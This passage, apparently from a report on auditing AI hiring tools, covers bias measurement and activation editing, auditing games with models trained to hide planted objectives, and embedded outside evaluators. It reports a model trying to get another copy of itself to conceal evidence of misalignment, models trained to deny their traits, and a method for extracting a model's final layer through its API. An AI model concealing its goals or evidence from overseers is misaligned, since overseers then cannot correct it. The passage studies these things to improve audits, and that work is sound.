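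If a résumé with a White name produces the activation (14, 7), the edit moves it back by 6 along the race direction. It subtracts 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8), leaving (10.4, 2.2). If the same résumé with a Black name produces (2, 1), the edit adds the same amount, giving (5.6, 5.8). Both activations are now at 8 along the race direction.

The two edited activations still differ. The scaling tilted *u* slightly away from the line between the averages, so some of the difference remains at right angles to *u*, and a later layer could in principle use it. If both numbers had varied equally, *u* would have followed that line and both activations would have ended up at (8, 4).

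Karvonen and Marks made this correction for race and gender together, for every word or word fragment and at every layer. They had first tried removing the component along each direction entirely, which in the example would move both activations to 0 instead of 8. Full removal worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

### What the edit changed

After the edit, the average gap was below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1 point. The largest gap in the Meta test was Mistral's preference for women, which fell from 6.8 points to 2.4.

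Some gaps under individual instructions are larger than these averages. With the hidden-assumptions instruction, the edited Gemma-3 12B still recommended 55.9% of women and 50.5% of men, a gap of 5.4 points. Averaging can also cancel gaps in opposite directions. Mistral's racial gap after the edit ranged from 3.2 points in favour of White candidates to 1.8 in favour of Black candidates, but averaged 0.6. With about 220 decisions per group under each instruction, chance could account for some of these differences.

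The edit did little harm to the models' general knowledge. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

The edit changed some hiring decisions much more. With the realistic Meta prompt, Gemma-3 12B recommended 48.3% of White candidates and 58.6% of Black candidates before the edit, and about 67% of each after it. Mistral's rate for Black candidates fell from 45.5% to 32.7%, while its rate for White candidates barely changed. Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B, which ended up well above its original rate for either group. An employer using an edited model would have to check how many candidates it advanced and whether they were still the right ones. The experiment didn't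 measure whether the models chose better or worse candidates after the edit.

The researchers removed names from the résumés and added membership of an alumni technology network, either at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or at a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points. Editing the race direction reduced both gaps to about 2 points or less, even though the researchers had calculated that direction from other texts that contained no such affiliations.

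A college also suggests prestige and location, so the output test alone could not establish that the models were responding to race. The success of the race edit makes it much more likely that they were. The evidence would be even stronger if Karvonen and Marks had edited a random direction in the same way and found that the gap remained, but they do not report such a control.

### What each kind of evidence contributed

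The paired tests found the bias in both commercial and open-weight models, but reading the models' stated reasons did not reveal it. With access to the activations, the researchers were able to reduce the bias and found evidence that it depended on how the models represented race and gender.

The experiment supports internal access more for repairing a tool than for detecting discrimination. An auditor running only the paired tests would have found that Mistral treated the same résumé differently under different names. But if no anti-bias instruction worked reliably, the vendor might have had no good way to fix the problem without access to the model's internals.

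Karvonen and Marks tried the edit only on open-weight models. A vendor that rents GPT-4o cannot apply it itself, because the edit has to run inside the model while it processes a résumé. The developer could apply the edit and let the vendor turn it on. The auditor could then repeat the paired tests on the edited version without seeing the weights, and the vendor would learn whether the edit worked for its own prompt.

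Internal access would be more valuable for auditing if it could predict bias that output tests had not yet triggered. Karvonen and Marks explored this too. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can often interpret, to look for race and gender features that influenced the yes-or-no answer. Models with more of these features seemed to develop larger gaps in realistic tests. But the researchers had only a few models and many possible ways to analyse them, so they worried that this pattern might be due to chance. They could not consistently predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

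### Limits of the experiment

The realistic prompts were still less detailed than those in a real hiring tool. They described the company at length but the job hardly at all. One of the researchers acknowledged this in the comments on the blog post, explaining that most of the résumés would have been a poor match for any specific job. A detailed list of requirements could make the candidates' qualifications matter more and their names less, or could introduce new biases.

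All the résumés in the main tests came from one field. The researchers compared only Black with White candidates and men with women, and did not test age, disability or other racial groups. They also did not compare the edit with fine-tuning. The researcher who replied to comments agreed that this would be worth doing but said it would need training examples on which the models were biased, and the models showed little bias on the simple examples.

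It is also unclear why company details produced the gaps. One commenter suggested that a model imitates the kind of screening it associates with companies such as Meta. The researcher found this plausible but could not explain why telling a model to be more selective sometimes also increased the gap.

### Newer models and unstated factors

More recent tests have found smaller gaps. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. But the study's prompt gave only the company, job title, location and date. It didn't describe the company's culture or limit the number of interviews. Such details mattered a lot in the Meta test, so GPT-5.4-mini might behave differently in a vendor's product.

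In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) reused the résumés from Karvonen and Marks to look for unstated factors in the decisions of seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Their system used one language model to propose factors that might matter and to edit the résumés, then compared the tested models' decisions. They counted a factor as unstated if the model cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. By this definition, five of the seven models had an unstated preference for women and five had one for candidates with Black-sounding names or affiliations, mostly of 3 to 5 points. About a third of the effects they detected across hiring, loans and university admissions had confidence intervals that included zero, so some of the individual findings are uncertain.

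Mentions of one race-related factor appeared in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses and 6% of GPT-4.1's. A reader would learn more from Grok's reasons, but a mention does not establish that race affected the decision. Grok's responses to loan applications sometimes noted a person's background and called it irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues needed paired tests to check whether race had affected the decisions.

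Asking a model to reason step by step does not reliably remove bias either. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, gave five open models multiple-choice questions about gender where the right answer was always that nobody could tell. On one set of questions, reasoning raised Llama-8B's share of right answers from 43% to 76%. On another, it lowered the share for QwQ, a model trained specifically to reason, from 85% to 68%. Small classifiers could usually predict from the activations whether a model would give a stereotyped answer, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Although the questions were not about hiring, the mixed results resemble those in the Meta test, where asking for reasons removed Gemini's racial gap but only reduced GPT-4o's.

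### Where the preferences come from

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested whether post-training produces these preferences, as Gaebler and colleagues suspected. This was possible because some developers release a model's weights from both before and after post-training. The study covered 29 models and 177 occupations, and compared ten such before-and-after pairs. Each model chose between two candidates whose résumés explicitly stated their gender, race and disability status.

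The post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. They chose disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Post-training increased the advantages for women and Black candidates about fivefold and the penalty for disabled candidates about two and a half times.

These multiples start from a low baseline. Before post-training, the models chose close to randomly and qualifications had almost no effect, so nothing else on the résumé could have had much effect either. Post-training also made qualifications count 3.4 to 4.5 times as much. Relative to qualifications, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew only a little, and the disability penalty shrank. Post-training may mostly have made the models' choices depend more on the résumé, including its demographic details.

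Wang and colleagues also looked inside the models by changing one label, such as disability status, and calculating how far the resulting change in activations pushed the model towards choosing that candidate. Post-training made this push more favourable for women and Black candidates and less favourable for disabled ones at the last layer of the open model Olmo-3-32B. In the safety examples from Olmo's published training data, disability came up less often than gender or race, and calls for disabled people's equality were rarer still. This imbalance is a plausible cause, but the researchers did not test it by retraining the model on different examples.

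### Whether a race direction works in another prompt

Auditors and developers would like to find a model's race direction once and use it for every job and prompt. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had already found this difficult before Karvonen and Marks began their work. They studied two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, whose biases differed from those Karvonen and Marks later found. Gemma, for instance, favoured White and Asian applicants.

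Nguyen and Tan trained an algorithm to find 500 directions in Gemma, rather than a single one, that together carried information about race. To check the result, they copied the part of the activations along these directions from one applicant to another. In up to 85% of cases, Gemma's decision then matched the one it gave when they changed the applicant's name. Replacing this part with an average across races reduced their measure of Gemma's bias by 57% in university admissions and 38% in hiring.

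They then tested whether the race directions from admissions also worked in other settings. An edit using those directions reduced the bias in hiring decisions by 63%. But when the admissions details were in a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the same edit cut Gemma's acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. When the profile stated the applicant's race outright, the edit reduced the bias, but so did averaging all the activations at that layer, so the reduction may not have depended on the race directions specifically.

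Karvonen and Marks deliberately took their directions from texts unlike the résumés they tested, and their edit carried over much better than Nguyen and Tan's. Their models were also several times larger, and they edited every layer, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited only one. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters. Until someone does, a vendor would have to repeat the output tests whenever it changed its prompt format, even if the developer had already edited the model.

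### Internal differences without different decisions

An auditor may also find differences in the activations that don't appear in the decisions. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) calculated an "expertise" direction in three small open models by comparing sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences by beginners. Pushing the activations along this direction changed the models' hiring rates. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the rate rose from 50% to 75%, and it fell to 25% when the researchers pushed the opposite way.

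Fuentes and Mueller report that the models' expertise scores differed between demographic groups even though their hiring rates did not differ significantly. They conclude that output tests can underestimate bias. But one of the three models, Llama-3-8B, recommended hiring 95% of candidates, which left little room for a gap in hiring rates to appear. A stricter cut-off might have revealed one without access to the model's internals. The same model often gave rejected candidates higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the score was a poor guide to how it made decisions. The paper is also inconsistent about whether scores differed by race in a separate test where the models answered professional questions, describing differences in the text but no significant ones in a chart caption.

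For an auditor, a result like this is a reason to run more paired tests, with harder cases and tighter limits.

### Whether editing out race could be unlawful

The activation edit may itself raise a legal question. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting the scores of "employment related tests", or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion also treats adjusting results by race as disparate treatment. Activation edits in hiring appear to be untested in court.

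A rejected applicant who would have got an interview from the unedited model could argue that the company adjusted their result because of their race. The developer needs examples labelled by race to calculate the edit, which moves an activation one way if the model represents the applicant as White and the other way if it represents them as Black. In the Meta test, the edit lowered Mistral's interview rate for Black candidates by 13 points.

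The company has a good answer, because it applies one formula to everyone, without recording anybody's race, before the model has produced a score to adjust. The formula is meant to make the decision the same whatever the name on the résumé, much as an employer might remove names before a recruiter reads the applications. This defence would be weaker if the company chose the target value, *b*, by trying settings until each group had the selection rate the company wanted.

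Leaving the model unchanged also carries a legal risk, because a rejected applicant could use the company's own paired tests as evidence of disparate treatment.

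## Audits of models with deliberately planted traits

Karvonen and Marks knew they were looking for the effects of race and gender, and an auditor who suspects a particular attribute can usually run a paired test. Internal access might matter more for factors that nobody suspects. To test this, researchers train a hidden trait into a model and have auditors look for it without telling them what it is. Because the researchers know what the trait is, they can count how often auditors find it with each method.

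### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the best-known of these games for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. This produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. The researchers instilled the objective partly with invented documents about the flaws, then trained the model not to reveal the objective.

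*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams identified the planted objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The successful teams inspected activations, searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing answers.

The game is weaker evidence for requiring internal access than it appears, because the winning teams had the training data as well as the model's internals, and the fourth team had neither. Auditors could get training data through access to records alone, and searching it for documents that describe a trait is a direct way to find that trait. This method would probably be less useful in a hiring audit, since a developer's files are unlikely to contain a document explaining that the model prefers men's résumés.

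### Tools for reading activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property of an input from the model's activations. To build a probe for an applicant's sex, an auditor would run résumés from men and women through the model, record the activations and train the classifier to tell the men's from the women's. The auditor has to choose the property in advance, so a probe cannot detect an unexpected one. Probes can also give false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), deception probes correctly flagged a model that was hiding its abilities, but also flagged harmless models with odd habits such as using double negatives.

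A sparse autoencoder does not need a property chosen in advance. It is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and rewrites each activation *v* as a weighted sum of them:

*v* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Nearly all the weights, *f*, are zero for any given word. People or another language model label each direction by looking at the texts that give it a high weight. The auditor can then read the labels of the few directions with nonzero weights.

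Researchers adopted these dictionaries because a single neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things, but the dictionaries may be less necessary than they thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that individual neurons describe a model's workings about as sparsely as a sparse autoencoder's features do. An auditor who could read neurons directly would not need to train an autoencoder for each model. But finding a neuron that clearly responded to women's colleges would not show that those colleges affected anyone's score.

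Other tools describe activations in words. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written description and then tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description has captured much of what distinguishes that activation from others.

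Anthropic tested natural language autoencoders in an automated version of its auditing game. According to the website Noqta, agents with the tool identified the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for the baselines. Most attempts failed, but some succeeded without access to the training data, so this is better evidence for giving auditors internal access than the original game was.

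The descriptions can also be fluent and wrong. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that true descriptions won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations, but only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent descriptions that falsified one, two or four claims, where guessing would give 50%. Suppose a description of the bookkeeper's application reads "a woman with a career gap, probably less committed". The auditor would most want to verify "probably less committed", which is the kind of detail that this test suggests is hard to check. Asking an activation oracle how sure it is does not help, since *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found no useful signal in its stated confidence. More training is not a reliable fix either, since Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found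 that extended training can make these tools worse at some auditing tasks.

### Success rates with and without internal access

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) describe one of the closest experimental parallels to a hidden hiring factor in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained one version of a model to answer questions on topics such as health as though the user were a woman, and another as though the user were a man. When asked directly, the model denied having any information about the user's gender.

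The most effective methods used only the model's outputs. In prefilling, for example, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model completes it. Such methods uncovered the user's gender more than 90% of the time. They did equally well on models that followed secret encoded instructions, but poorly on models that were hiding a single word. Methods that used model internals also helped, but less. One reason is that a model can refuse to answer a question without drawing on the secret, so its activations may not contain it. An auditor looking for a hiring bias should therefore record activations while the model is screening résumés, rather than while it is answering questions about its own fairness.

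*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) later narrowed the gap. Its oracle found the hidden word 21% of the time, up from 4% for the best earlier internal method, and the encoded instructions 59% of the time, up from 52%. The oracle matched or beat the best output-only method on two of the three secrets.

However, these auditors started with a large advantage. In the gender test, the auditor knew the secret was the user's gender and only had to choose between two answers.

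Sheshadri and colleagues set a harder task by planting one of 14 traits, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in each of 56 models. They varied how they trained the models to have the traits and not to confess them. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its trait, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool.

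| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Output-only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts from a helper model | Output-only | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with varied prompts from a helper model | Output-only | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with varied prompts from a helper model | Output-only | 51.6% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | Internal | 22.3% |

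The helper model mattered a great deal. Without it, the same three output-only tools did no better than chatting.

Internal tools helped with some models. When researchers planted the trait using documents and gave the model milder training against confession, the five internal tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. With stronger training against confession, the tools made the agent slightly worse on average. The agent sometimes followed false leads, because models pushed towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have. Sometimes it had useful evidence but drew the wrong conclusion or none.

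One of the better cases for internal access was a model that was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified the trait in 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder raised that to 8 and an activation oracle to 14, but two of the output-only tools reached 15. A case more like discrimination was a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this, but with the tool that wrote the user's side of the conversation, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the trait had been planted.

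Some of these "output-only" methods require more than access to the model's outputs. Prefilling and writing the user's turn require control over the exact text that the model receives, which an employer using a vendor's product would not normally have. An auditor might need the model developer's help to get that control, but would not need the weights.

The scoring was also lenient. The agent was told that each model had a planted trait, and nine wrong guesses carried no penalty. A regulator who made ten accusations against a vendor and got only one right would be doing poorly. However, Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help to use their tools well.

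### When the stated reasons are false

Output-only methods work well when auditors can get the model to reveal its secret in words. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the model's words are misleading. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models gave true reasons for their decisions, some gave none, and some were designed to hide what they relied on by giving false reasons based on irrelevant facts.

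An auditing agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the rest. The table shows how often it was right.

| What the agent had besides the ten decisions | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching (internal) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder (internal) | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

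Relevance patching, which is related to gradients, estimates how much each fact contributed to the decision. Simply reading the reasons was the best method when they were true, but slightly worse than having nothing when they were false. With false reasons, relevance patching added nearly 4 points, and its advantage grew to about 10 points when the agent saw only three decisions.

But a simple program that used only the ten decisions did almost as well. It listed rules consistent with those decisions and took a majority vote among them, which gave 78.5% accuracy on the models with false reasons. The program did have the advantage of being given the form of the rule.

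The agents also could not choose which cases to examine. A hiring auditor who can submit applications can run paired tests, which are a much better option. Relevance patching would be most useful where an auditor has few decisions to study and cannot generate more.

### Representing an attribute and using it

A model can contain information about an applicant's race without that information affecting its recommendation, as *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) notes in a hiring example.

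Suppose both tools represent an applicant with two numbers. The first, *s*, is 1 for a man and −1 for a woman. The second, *e*, measures relevant experience. The tools calculate their scores differently:

Tool A: score = 50 + 5*e*

Tool B: score = 50 + 5*e* + 3*s*

If a man and a woman both have an *e* of 4, tool A gives both 70, while tool B gives the man 73 and the woman 67. A probe for sex would be right every time on both tools, because both contain the same *s*. An auditor who reported the probe's accuracy as evidence of discrimination would be wrong about tool A.

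An auditor can distinguish the tools by setting *s* to 0 for everyone. Tool A's scores do not change, while tool B now gives both applicants 70. A paired test would also have caught tool B, by showing a 6-point difference between a man's name and a woman's, but the intervention adds evidence about how the name affects the score. A name can suggest class and age as well as sex. If fixing *s* removes the whole difference, the name probably affects the score through the model's representation of sex. Karvonen and Marks's activation editing provided this kind of evidence for race.

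Interventions can also give misleading results. If the edit accidentally lowered everyone's *e* by 1, tool A's scores would fall by 5, and the auditor might conclude that sex had mattered. The auditor can check for this by making an edit of the same size in a random direction. A model may also store the same information in several places, so that editing only one of them changes nothing even though the model uses the attribute.

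Zhong and colleagues tested how well different tools distinguish facts that a model's hidden rule uses from facts that are merely present. They measured how much importance each tool assigned to each fact and what explained the variation. With relevance patching, whether a fact was part of the rule explained about 56% of the variation. With the logit lens, which translates activations into the words they most favour, it explained only about 2%, while the identity of the fact explained 47%. Signals from sparse autoencoders identified the facts in the rule no better than chance. On résumés, tools like these last two might show gender as prominent for every applicant, whether or not it affected anyone's score.

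### Planted demographic biases

No published experiment appears to have planted a hiring bias in a model and compared auditors with and without access to its internals. In the closest study, *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained versions of an open model to answer medical questions with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients.

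An auditing agent then investigated 163 of these models. It started with ten answers that showed the model's bias and could ask the model further questions. The agent found racial bias most easily, then gender bias, then age bias. Adding tools that access the model's internals helped it find racial bias, but steering the activations towards honesty made it worse at finding age bias.

Without internal tools, the agent did best on models whose written reasoning openly used the bias (a correlation of 0.79). That success may not carry over to hiring, because the reasoning that Karvonen and Marks examined did not mention race or gender. The ten starting examples also made the agent's task easier than a real audit, where nobody has already identified the biased decisions.

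To test their automated search for unstated factors, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases by adding secret instructions to a model's prompt to favour or penalise certain applicants. Their output-only system detected 34 of the 40 biases and got the direction right each time. It missed the other six because it wrongly classified ordinary financial reasoning as an open mention of the factor, which suggests that the decisions concerned loans. The test closely resembles a case where a vendor writes a biased prompt, which an auditor with access to records could read. It is less like a case where the underlying model picked up a preference in training.

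### Planted traits and learned biases

Planted traits may be unrealistically easy to find, because training a finished model on a narrow set of examples can leave obvious traces in its activations. In an early draft, Cywiński and colleagues found that methods using model internals worked unrealistically well on one kind of model. They corrected this by mixing unrelated conversations into its training.

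Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method affects whether internal tools can find a planted trait. They planted harmless traits, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models using seven methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same trait showed it about equally often. The tools still found the trait much more readily in some models than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers had worked it into the original training data, which is closer to how a hiring bias would arise. Traits were harder still to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. A developer that trains a small, cheap model on a larger one's output might pass on a bias this way.

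Hiring biases are also weaker than most planted traits. In one of the medical models, the planted bias determined about three-quarters of the relevant answers, so a handful of examples could reveal the pattern. The gaps in the résumé experiments were often only a few percentage points, and an agent that asks a few dozen questions could easily miss them.

The effect of concealment is less clear. Many of the planted-trait models were trained not to reveal their traits, which a hiring model normally would not be. But the most successful output-only methods work by getting a model to describe its hidden trait, and a model that slightly favors certain names may be unable to describe that preference. Prefilling might then produce nothing, or an invented confession.

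A more relevant experiment would plant a preference of a few percentage points in a résumé-screening model by slanting a small share of its ordinary training examples. All auditors could run paired tests, but only some would also have the weights. To show that internal access helps, the auditors with the weights would have to use it to find something that the paired tests had missed.

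## Outside evaluators, remote tools and secure hardware at model developers

In the planted-trait experiments, the researchers had trained the models themselves and could give auditors the weights. A vendor that rents a general-purpose model has no weights to give, so an auditor who wants to look inside needs access from the model's developer. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. The companies wanted the evaluators to study dangers such as models evading human control, not hiring, but the terms of access show what a developer will currently accept. Technical methods also exist for testing a closed model from outside and for checking which model produced an answer.

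### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic has started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. They can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do.

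Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories. Anthropic gives information about training as an example of what may be too commercially sensitive to publish. An auditor trying to explain why a model prefers certain names would need that kind of information, and might have to leave it out of the report.

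### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on the assessment, evaluators may get source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | What it can use |
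|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records, approved staff |
| Goodfire | Training runs, faults and alignment | Model internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Outputs from checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
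| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A few models, their raw written reasoning, selected tests and transcripts |

Goodfire is the only one of the four whose announced method is to analyse model internals, so its researchers should be able to study activations as Karvonen and Marks did in open-weight models. However, their main audience is OpenAI's staff, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. None of the four assessments concerns discrimination, nor do METR's published reviews of Anthropic.

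OpenAI's terms on publication are more restrictive than Anthropic's in some ways. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact other non-public information. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Readers of New York's bias audits usually cannot even find out what access the auditor had.

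Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask the team to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. The team cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

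Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Access to internal messages would also matter in a discrimination case, where they may be the best evidence of what a company knew.

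Some of the arguments for placing evaluators inside a developer do not apply to hiring audits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release come too late, because a model may do serious harm while the developer is using it internally. Job applicants are affected by a model only after its release. Apollo's concern that models may recognise a test applies equally to hiring audits.

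### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR had already evaluated models under weaker terms. In June 2026, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, including a version with fewer safeguards, and could see the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents that an outsider with only the public product could not have learned about, such as the model trying to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

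OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report. METR (2026) says this requirement did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In an earlier review, METR (2025) had to remove a comparison between a published OpenAI paper and a previous draft because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential.

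Access to Anthropic's records revealed a difference between what the company published and what it believed. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A vendor could mislead readers in the same way by reporting that an impact ratio was "above four-fifths" when the estimate was 0.81 and the margin of error was wide.

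METR reviewed the risk report as part of a wider assessment. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring the acceleration of AI R&D directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of what METR could and could not discuss, so readers know that evidence is missing but cannot check it.

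Redactions have not always been this heavy. A year earlier, METR (2025) had judged Anthropic's redactions to another report justified on balance. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to their most capable internal models, and METR reported that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. Developers seem to withhold most when the evidence would help a competitor. The results of a paired résumé test would not help one, so an auditor could probably publish them. An explanation that depended on how the developer had trained the model would be much more likely to be redacted.

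### What the EU code of practice asks for

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers in Europe a more general reason to let evaluators in. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. Developers that sign it agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator is available.

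Under the code, developers should give evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its activations, gradients and the raw numbers behind each output. Evaluators should also get the information they need, such as relevant training data and earlier test results. They should have enough time as well, and the code's suggested minimum is 20 business days for most evaluations.

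On paper, this list is fuller than what either American arrangement offers. However, the code requires developers to always assess only four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but an auditor who wanted activations to study hiring would first have to persuade the developer that its model's bias was a systemic risk. The evaluators also work by agreement with the developer, unlike the experts the Commission can appoint under Article 92.

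### Testing a model without taking the weights

An auditor does not have to sit in the developer's office. A remote interface lets someone outside run tests on a model's activations while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues proposed an arrangement of this kind in 2024. For the model behind the bookkeeper's screening software, it could work as follows:

1. The developer loads a particular version of the model on its own server.
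2. The auditor writes a short program that specifies the test résumés, the layers to observe and any change to the activations, such as Karvonen and Marks's race edit.
3. The developer's software checks that the program uses only approved operations.
4. The server runs each résumé with and without the edit and records the model's answers.
5. The server sends the auditor the answers and some agreed averages, then deletes the raw activations.

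Researchers already use much of this technology with open-weight models. *NNsight and NDIF* (2025), by Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, describes a shared service that lets users read and alter the activations of models they could not afford to run themselves. The service has hosted a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. This shows that remote access to activations works on a very large model, but not that it would protect a secret model, since anyone can download Llama's weights.

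A closed model needs the checks in steps 3 and 5 because activations could help someone copy it. Suppose a model has 50 layers and computes 5,000 numbers per layer for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A résumé of 1,000 tokens then produces 250 million numbers, and the numbers from thousands of résumés would be useful for training an imitation. Even ordinary outputs can leak part of a model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 by querying the public API (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). If the interface returned only yes-or-no answers and a few averages, an auditor could copy very little.

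But tight restrictions also make some audits impossible. An auditor who suspects that a model uses race can specify the right test in advance, but one looking for an unsuspected factor has to explore and follow up odd results, and may need operations that nobody thought to approve. A remote interface is therefore much better for confirming a suspected mechanism than for discovering a new one, although discovery is where internal access is supposed to have its greatest advantage over paired tests.

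The developer also sees every test it runs. It could use the auditor's résumés to adjust the model before the next audit, unless the contract forbids this or the auditor can keep the résumés secret.

### Whether the audited model is the one in use

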